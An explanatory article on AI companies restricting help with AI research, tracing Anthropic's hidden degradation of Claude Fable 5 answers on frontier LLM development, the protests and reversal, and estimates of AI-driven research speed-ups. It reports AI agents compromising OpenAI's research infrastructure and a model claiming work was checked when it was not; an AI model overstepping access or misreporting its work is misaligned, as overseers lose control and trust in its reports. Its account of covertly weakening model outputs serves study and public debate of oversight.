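# Restricting AI help with AI research: safety policy or protection from competitors?

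## What does it mean to restrict AI help with AI research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and some limit how much outsiders may use those models for the same purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against helping with "frontier LLM development". A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Anthropic presents the safeguard as a way to slow progress that could outpace safety, while critics see it as withholding a useful tool from competitors.

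The dispute is over AI help with AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new or better AI models, including work on training methods, software and chips. How developers build a frontier model determines what a restriction on this help would withhold.

### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, starting with data. Developers gather a huge number of examples, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and harmful material and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. An AI assistant can write the filtering code, sort the documents and produce new training material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training data.

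Pretraining comes next and is the most expensive stage. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. It works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the engineering is keeping those chips busy and diagnosing failures, and an AI assistant can save days of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would have expected this to take two to three days.

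Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Post-training turns it into a usable product. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. AI systems help by writing practice problems and marking the answers. Between rounds of training, developers test what the model can do, where it fails and whether it is dangerous. AI assistants write many of those tests and read through the results. The developer then decides whether to deploy the model and who can use it.

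Assistants contribute least to deciding what to do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sorts AI R&D into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the company's own researchers and finds that agents work in all six phases, but that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write.

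People often confuse distillation with the help described above. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" to copy its abilities. Because it requires an existing teacher, distillation alone cannot push past the best existing model, but help with pretraining software can. Anthropic therefore runs separate filters against distillation and against frontier LLM development.

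### Why a faster loop worries people

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a range of cases. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and say that Anthropic has not reached that point. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group of safety-minded researchers who could not agree on conditions for going ahead, partly because they had different processes in mind. He observes that the loop seems to be running already if AI only has to do some of the steps and speed up the whole process.

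Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how AI research could speed itself up. Better models amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better models, but each further advance takes more effort as easy discoveries run out. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between these two effects once AI does all of the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

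The condition about other obstacles is hard to meet. Experiments need chips, useful data may run short, and a large training run can take three months or more however skilled its designers are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, notes that such obstacles usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow in AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, let alone close.

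The safety concern applies whenever the loop of AI improving AI speeds up some things more than others, even without an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, names three things that could fall behind: technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Safety research is vulnerable because much of it involves checking how models behave. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that no satisfactory theory explains how a model will carry its training into new situations, so researchers have to watch what it does. One of their main methods is reading the model's written reasoning, but he reports that they can rely on this less and less as models improve. If a new generation of models arrives before researchers have finished examining the last, undetected problems pass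 into the systems that build the next generation.

The same automation might also speed up safety research, as OpenAI hopes. So the pace of capabilities matters only relative to the pace of safeguards, and restricting AI help could in principle slow either one.

### The means of restriction

A developer can withhold this help in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on how hard it would be for a determined user to get the help anyway.

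| Means | Whom it binds | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Every customer who accepts them | The rule, if they have read it |
| Closing an account | The customer who loses access | That access has ended, though perhaps not why |
| Classifier with refusal or fallback | Anyone whose request the classifier flags | That the strongest model did not answer, provided the developer says so |
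| Silent degradation | Anyone whose request the classifier flags | Nothing about the individual answer; at most, that such a policy exists |
| No general release | Everyone outside the company except partners it selects | That they have no access; possibly not even that the model exists |

A contractual ban depends on customers' willingness to follow it. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company justified its new safeguard partly by arguing that technical enforcement reaches the actors most willing to break those terms. A developer can penalize a breach by closing the customer's account, but by the time it notices the breach, it has already given the help, and the customer may come back under another name.

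A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests and flags those in a restricted category before the user gets an answer. The developer can then refuse the request or use fallback, which means passing it to a less capable model and telling the user. Fallback is less restrictive than refusal because the user still gets an answer and can judge whether it is good enough. Every classifier makes mistakes, including false positives, which are permitted requests wrongly flagged. A university group studying small models, for example, may word its questions much as a frontier laboratory would. Some developers therefore offer trusted access, which lifts the restriction for users who pass a check, though the developer decides who counts as legitimate.

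Silent degradation uses the same kind of detection, but the model still replies, and the developer secretly and deliberately makes the reply worse. The developer can do this by rewriting the prompt before the model processes it, pushing the model's internal signals in a chosen direction, or switching in a slightly retrained version. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first chose this approach for Fable 5, then made the limit visible after an outcry. Secrecy makes the method effective. A user who is refused can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or go to another supplier, but a user who gets a subtly bad answer may build on it for weeks. Unfortunately, the same can happen to a user whom the classifier flagged by mistake.

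The surest way for a developer to deny help is to withhold the model. Anthropic partly did this with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, by giving access only to vetted partners. At the other extreme, a developer can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people run the model on their own machines, the developer can't close their accounts or control their requests, and has little beyond the licence to restrict how they use it.

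### Outside users and the developer's own staff

All five means restrict outsiders, and none, as described, limits internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before anyone else could. Chan and colleagues point out that companies normally use the systems that matter for AI R&D internally first, and could automate a great deal there without outsiders seeing it.

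AI use by ordinary users and inside AI companies differs in scale as well as in permission. As an experiment, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could, with only an ordinary user's access. From a single prompt, it built a small and rather poor model, then tried to improve it. He attributes the poor result mainly to scale, since an ordinary user gets few computing resources and no access to the newest internal model. He infers that more capable AI is doing similar work inside the companies, with far more resources and fewer restrictions.

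A limit on customers is therefore different from a limit on AI R&D. If the danger lies in the pace of the whole field, the leading company contributes to it at least as much as those behind, and a rule that exempts that company misses much of the problem. A symmetric restriction would cover the developer's internal use as well as its customers. Developers have shown that they can limit themselves, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power used for Astra-class work fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the loss. Even an internal limit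 can therefore shift research to other models more than it reduces the total.

A rule that restricts outsiders more than Anthropic itself can still be in good faith. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. If its own safeguards really are better, the same help from Claude is safer inside Anthropic than outside. But that depends on Anthropic's conduct, and outsiders need evidence that its safeguards are better.

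### One refusal, three motives

Suppose an engineer asks a frontier model for help with software that splits a training run across thousands of chips, and the model's developer refuses after a classifier flags the request. Such software is needed because no single chip could hold the model being trained or get through the data in a reasonable time. It gives each chip a share of the work, passes results between the chips after every step, and saves progress so that one broken part does not ruin the run. Better software also gets more training out of the same chips because the costly hardware spends less time waiting.

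The developer may want to slow dangerous progress. Getting more training from the same chips would give this engineer's employer a stronger model sooner, and nobody has shown that the employer will test it properly.

The restriction may instead be meant to protect national security. The researcher asking for help could work for a laboratory in a rival state that is short of chips and can partly make up for the shortage with efficient software. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could let a state turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and Anthropic's risk assessment lists AI among the fields where fast research could upset the global balance of power. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

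Or the developer may be protecting its business. The engineer works for a competitor, and saving that company months of work on training software would weaken the developer's lasting advantage over rivals.

The engineer sees the same refusal whether the rule is meant to protect national security, safety or commercial interests, but the exceptions would differ. A national security rule would have no reason to exclude a competitor in the same country. A safety rule could allow that competitor once it had shown adequate safeguards, and the developer would have to explain why its own engineers may make the same request. A purely commercial rule would exclude the competitor however safe it was, but might allow a foreign university that sells nothing.

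Real companies can have more than one of these motives, and their staff may hold them sincerely. Favaro and Clark argue that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. A company that agrees, and considers itself one of the cautious ones, has a safety reason to stay ahead of its rivals, and its shareholders also want it to stay ahead.

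## What did Anthropic restrict in Claude Fable 5, and what changed after the protests?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and described the model's limits in two documents that did not match. In the launch post, Anthropic told customers that classifiers would stop Fable 5 from answering in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but estimated that they would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related questions was enough.

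Anthropic disclosed a fourth restricted area only in the system card, a 319-page account of the model's tests and safeguards. Page 13 stated that Anthropic was also limiting help with frontier LLM development, and that users would not see when it did so. Understanding AI described the statement as "tucked away" there.

### The original safeguard

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, which was part of Section 1.5, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the central part in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic gave three examples of restricted work: pretraining pipelines, which prepare data and feed it to the model; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training over many chips; and the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips themselves. The passage didn't define the restricted work, so anyone working on something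 similar had to guess where the limit began.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted the opening of the passage, where Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how severe the risk from faster AI development was.

In the other three areas, a different model took over. Here Anthropic chose silent degradation, and it named three methods it might use:

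- **Prompt modification** can be as simple as adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** act while the model is working out its answer. The model represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers, *h*. Engineers add another list, *v*, which they have chosen because it pushes the output towards or away from some behaviour. The model then continues from *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push.
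- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** leaves nearly all of the model's weights alone and trains a small number of them, or a small added set. Engineers can switch an added set on for some requests and off for others.

Each method can weaken an answer slightly or a great deal. Anthropic did not say which method it had chosen or how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent only an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about three in ten of their requests, or more. Companies that build AI probably send far more than the average customer, which would lower that share. The estimate doesn't include how often the safeguard would act on the wrong person.

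### The protests

The backlash began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jonathon Ready published a post whose title claimed that Claude could sabotage a competitor's app. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but because the safeguard was invisible, customers could not confirm that it stayed within that target.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, and people began protesting it before anyone had shown that a particular answer had been weakened. Some later coverage misreported how people had found out. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not mention it. The original safeguard did not pass requests to another model.

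Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights to impose them and consistent in telling users about them. In Interconnects, he objected that Anthropic treated AI research differently. He asked why it had not used a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model too, and concluded that the measure looked far more like protection of a competitive position. He also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", meaning that it no longer does what its user intends. Lambert, who builds models for a living, wrote that he could no longer trust the best available one in his own field.

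The inconsistency he pointed to was real, and Anthropic had not explained it in the card. But it does not establish a commercial motive, because a developer might have technical reasons for treating one category differently. Anthropic offered such reasons two days later.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, worried about the damage to AI safety as a cause. Goldman reported that, in Ball's view, the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. That hurts anyone who wants to restrict AI for safety reasons, including developers that had no part in the decision.

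Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained about the effect on other sciences. He joked that a researcher using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would now find Claude getting "a bit dumb" whenever the AI part came up. Taken literally, this overstated the policy, since a model for medical research is not a frontier LLM. But the two kinds of work overlap. Anthropic's launch post described how Mythos 5 had assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine-learning model to match cells that do the same job in different species. A biologist who wanted that kind of help would ask about data pipelines and training runs, and a classifier would have to infer from the details that the model was small and unrelated to language.

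The critics also included AI safety experts who normally side with Anthropic, and safety researchers had particular reason to be concerned. Many of their experiments involve training models, for example to test whether different data makes a model more honest. If a researcher uses code written by Fable 5 for such an experiment and finds no effect, and Anthropic might have weakened that code, the researcher can't tell whether the idea or the code was at fault. An open refusal would have delayed the researcher without affecting the result.

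Secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct, because users can't report a false positive they don't know about. Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, but it would have had to recognise legitimate requests from those records without hearing from the people who made them.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI also objected that Anthropic was leaving itself free to use its top model for the same research. Other prominent figures focused on the model's abilities. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the release but called the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

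### The apology and the reasons for secrecy

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic told the magazine Wired that it would make the safeguard visible. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Its account for developers gave the fullest explanation, in a statement that *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced. Starting that week, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and users would see each time this happened. Developers using Claude through its programming interface (API) would get a reason for each refusal.

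Anthropic said it had chosen secrecy in order to release Fable 5 quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives, because users can't see the classifier's decisions. If they could, they would learn something about where the restrictions begin, and the developer would have to add a safety margin that also covered some innocent requests.

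This is a coherent engineering argument, and it would explain why AI research was treated differently even if competition played no part. Anthropic had spent months improving the safeguards it needed before a general release of such a model, and it may have had no comparable classifier ready for frontier LLM development. But the argument ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. A visible false positive gives one user a worse answer, while an invisible safeguard gives every user in the field a reason to doubt every answer, including the great majority that Anthropic never touched. Reducing false positives does not make up for that if the people affected stop relying on the model.

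A visible limit was also possible, since Anthropic announced one within two days, though with lower accuracy. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, it wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision after the launch. Anthropic could therefore have started with a visible but less accurate limit, or released the model without this limit until it had a better one.

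Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. In a note added to his Interconnects piece on 11 June, Lambert credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern, but he did not think the change fully repaired the broken trust. The US government's suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control authority was unrelated to the policy or its reversal. Wondrasek's *Anthropic's Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow* dates the suspension to within 72 hours of the launch.

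### How the system card changed

On 11 June Anthropic replaced the original passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

| | Original card, 9 June | Revised card, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | An Opus model answers, or the API blocks the request |
| Notice to the user | None | The name of the model that answered, or a reason for the block |
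| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same |
| Work that should be unaffected | The vast majority of coding | The vast majority of AI development or research |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No estimate |

The new assurance about unaffected work is a stronger promise than the old one, and it directly addresses the people who had protested. But a safeguard could leave nearly all coding alone and still affect a large share of AI research, since most programmers do no AI research. Anthropic also removed its traffic estimate from the section at the same time, so outsiders had no figure to judge the promise by. It dropped a phrase linking the limit to recent models' ability to speed up their own development, but kept the worry about accelerating other developers and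 the reference to its terms of service.

Fallback also depends on how customers use Claude. In the Claude apps, another model answers automatically. The API by default blocks the request and returns a category, and another model answers only if the developer has set this up. Companies that build Claude into their own software may therefore get a refusal where app users get an answer.

In another correction, Anthropic deleted a footnote on the alignment properties of models running the first version of the safeguard. The footnote was in the part of the risk assessment about the danger that a misaligned Claude might undermine research inside other large AI developers. Under the original policy, Anthropic itself would have made Claude perform worse on some of that research without telling the researchers. A model that underperforms because its developer made it do so is a different problem from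 one that underperforms because it is misaligned, but the researchers relying on it would have had similar trouble telling what had gone wrong.

Anthropic's coding results give some idea of how much a user loses when Opus 4.8 takes over, though it published no comparison on frontier LLM development itself. On the "Diamond" subset of FrontierCode, a test built from real changes to open-source software, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent. FrontierSWE gives models 20 hours for each of 17 large engineering problems, including designing new optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Fable 5 came first on average performance and Opus 4.8 came second. An engineer flagged by the classifier would thus get much weaker help on the hardest tasks, but would still have one of the best assistants available.

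### What the first version did to the model

Anthropic also calls the limit "competitive use safeguards" in Section 7.6 of the card. The section is part of an assessment of model welfare, meaning whether a model's circumstances might be bad for the model itself. Anthropic looks for apparent distress in what the model writes and in internal signals that researchers associate with distress, without claiming to know that Claude has feelings.

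Early prototypes of the safeguard caused signs of distress in the model. Its reasoning failed repeatedly, in a way that resembled what Anthropic had called "answer thrashing" in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then tracked distress while developing the safeguard, and reports that the launched version caused no more distress than running the model with no safeguard.

The reasoning failures matter even if models can't suffer, because they suggest that it is hard to make a model slightly worse at one thing in a controlled way. Anthropic's first attempts to make Claude less effective at certain tasks disrupted the model's reasoning. Section 7.6 reports on distress in the launched version but does not separately report how often reasoning still failed, so it does not show what kind of answer a flagged user would have received.

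Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5's responses included several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. In later interviews, its responses favored the visible fallback over the original design but still included some concerns. These responses are weak evidence about the merits of either version, because training shapes a model's statements about its own treatment. Anthropic notes that they included repeated requests that researchers not take Mythos 5's self-reports at face value.

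The name "competitive use" matches the rule in Anthropic's terms against developing competing models, which the company had openly cited as one of its grounds, though the name could also look like an admission. It confirms that Anthropic's staff thought of the restricted work as competition, but it can't show whether they would have restricted it without a safety concern.

### Later Claude models

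Anthropic did not extend the limit to every new model, including Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July 2026. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, this model has no fallback for frontier LLM development. Anthropic also estimated that Opus 5's guardrails would activate 85 percent less often than those of Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

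The limit returned with Opus 5.5 in September. Darth Sahara (2026) reported it on 24 September in *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. On the help page, Anthropic describes classifiers, similar to those on the Fable models, that cover a small set of abilities, such as writing kernels for certain machine-learning accelerators. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, directly on a chip. Training repeats these operations so many times that small gains in speed add up. When the classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, Opus 5 answers it instead.

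The permitted level of help rises as Anthropic releases better models. When the classifier flagged a user on Fable 5 in June, the user got Opus 4.8. A user flagged on Opus 5.5 in September got Opus 5, which Anthropic says improves on Opus 4.8 across the board. Anthropic is withholding the advantage its newest models have over the next-best ones, and outsiders eventually get much of that advantage. If the purpose is to delay other developers, the delay may last only months.

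Another Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, gives the current terms for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its examples of restricted work are now distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but Anthropic does not say that it now permits them. It also does not say which chips count as non-standard, which matters to a company that wants to train models on hardware it designs itself.

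Customers can still miss the limit on frontier LLM development. In the introduction to the Fable 5.1 system card, dated 1 September, Anthropic names the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity but not this one. The help page lists all three. That page does not cover the successor model presented in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so it does not show whether the limit applies to that model. Anthropic's documents also do not show whether OpenAI or Google restrict similar requests, so they do not establish an industry practice.

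Users of Fable 5 and 5.1 now see a notice when the model switches and a label on the answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude produces any output, in categories that include frontier LLM development. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026.

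If that is right, the accuracy problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for secrecy in June had become manageable within about three months, with the safeguard visible. But "lowest" is only relative to Anthropic's other classifiers. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity work, so a category could have a lower rate and still flag many legitimate requests. The page doesn't list a rate for any category.

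AI researchers wrongly flagged by the classifier also have fewer remedies than biologists or security specialists. Organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with fewer restrictions through Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic's help pages list no such programme for frontier LLM development. A university group can send feedback about a blocked request, but the pages describe no way for it to show that it is not a frontier developer.

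## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Anthropic's safety argument only works if the help it withholds would speed up AI research substantially. If Fable 5 saved an AI developer one afternoon a month, blocking it would annoy developers without noticeably slowing research. Estimates of the benefit vary widely, partly because people use "speed-up" for different quantities: how much sooner someone finishes a task, how much more research a person gets done, and how much faster a company's models improve. Even when people finish tasks much faster, models can improve only modestly faster.

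### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI makes 60 percent of research time five times faster and leaves the other 40 percent alone. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes

0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52,

which is a speed-up of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Even if AI did its 60 percent instantly, the project would still take 0.4, a speed-up of only 2.5. The ceiling comes from the untouched work, such as waiting for a training run or arguing about what to try next. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), and it can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

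This assumes that people keep doing the same kinds of project in the same proportions, but they may not. When code takes less time to write, a team can test ten versions of an idea instead of two. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to account for this in an analysis published in July (METR, 2026). He used Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code output and assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time before AI. He then applied the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which plenty of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another, and got a speed-up per researcher of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

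If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, the speed-up would be at most twofold, and a team that spent its time well would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that the bottleneck is fairly loose, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

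### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for automated AI R&D. In June 2026, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had not crossed the threshold in either way. The next month, OpenAI similarly placed none of its GPT-5.6 models at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

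To judge whether Mythos 5 could replace its staff, Anthropic relied mainly on their experience with the model before release. It did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also searched 886 everyday uses for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, an engineer asked it to watch a software release. It reported no errors, but it had searched for only one kind while 77,000 of another kind piled up. Catching such mistakes takes up part of the time the model saves.

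Anthropic tracks the pace of progress by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Anthropic ECI, adapted from an index by Epoch AI. When the scores are plotted over time, a steeper trend line means faster progress. Mythos Preview scored 158.9, a jump above the earlier trend line, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 161.3. Anthropic reasoned that if the jump had been the start of a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the line, and it was not. The reasoning is sound, but two models released about two months apart are weak evidence about a slope, and the error ranges on their scores mostly overlap.

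Anthropic's automated research tests can no longer rule out dangerous ability, because models now pass them. Mythos 5 beat the top human mark on all but one. On a test of kernel writing, it made the code 431 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-times speedup with 40 hours of human effort. It also sped up the training of a small language model about 70 times, compared with about 33 times for Opus 4.8, the model that took over flagged requests in June. These are very large gains on work close to what Anthropic restricts.

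The rest of Anthropic's evidence came from internal measures that combine staff estimates of productivity with data on AI use and output. Anthropic concluded from these that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, but that the speedup fell "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It also concluded that AI helped more with engineering execution than with research judgment. It published only some of the measures, citing competitive reasons. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It said it would need harder tasks and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

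### Why such figures are hard to trust

METR was less satisfied with an earlier round of this evidence, in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff with a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that METR thought unlikely to produce well-calibrated replies. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The most serious objection was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could do all of the research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

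METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Surveys and controlled experiments are better methods, but both have problems. Surveys are cheap, but as METR (2026) noted when it ran one in the spring, people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. One such question is how much longer last month's work would have taken without AI. A controlled experiment can instead compare people working with and without AI. METR (2026) had been running one with software developers, but by February it could no longer rely on the results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment was losing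 the people who probably gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time tasks reliably when a developer used several AI agents at once.

By August Anthropic had changed its position, saying in its next Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR saw a private version of the report, which was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".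 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside measurement so far came on 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

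Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

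Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. If he is right, Anthropic's June interpretation of its two data points was reasonable at the time but is now out of date.

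A doubled pace could have causes other than AI assistance, and some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably did. Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview gains it could identify to human research. Earlier, Epoch AI had found an industry-wide acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's current pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration.

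That guess helps reconcile METR's figure with Anthropic's. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research done without AI. If progress runs at 2 times the old rate and AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, then progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI then multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is significantly faster but not twice as fast.

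Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is nearly word for word the reason it gave for restricting Fable 5. Because of the redactions, the public largely has to trust the company and one evaluator about the size of the danger.

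Anthropic revised its threshold in July. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model now crosses it when two conditions are met. Overall progress must be running, or Anthropic must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

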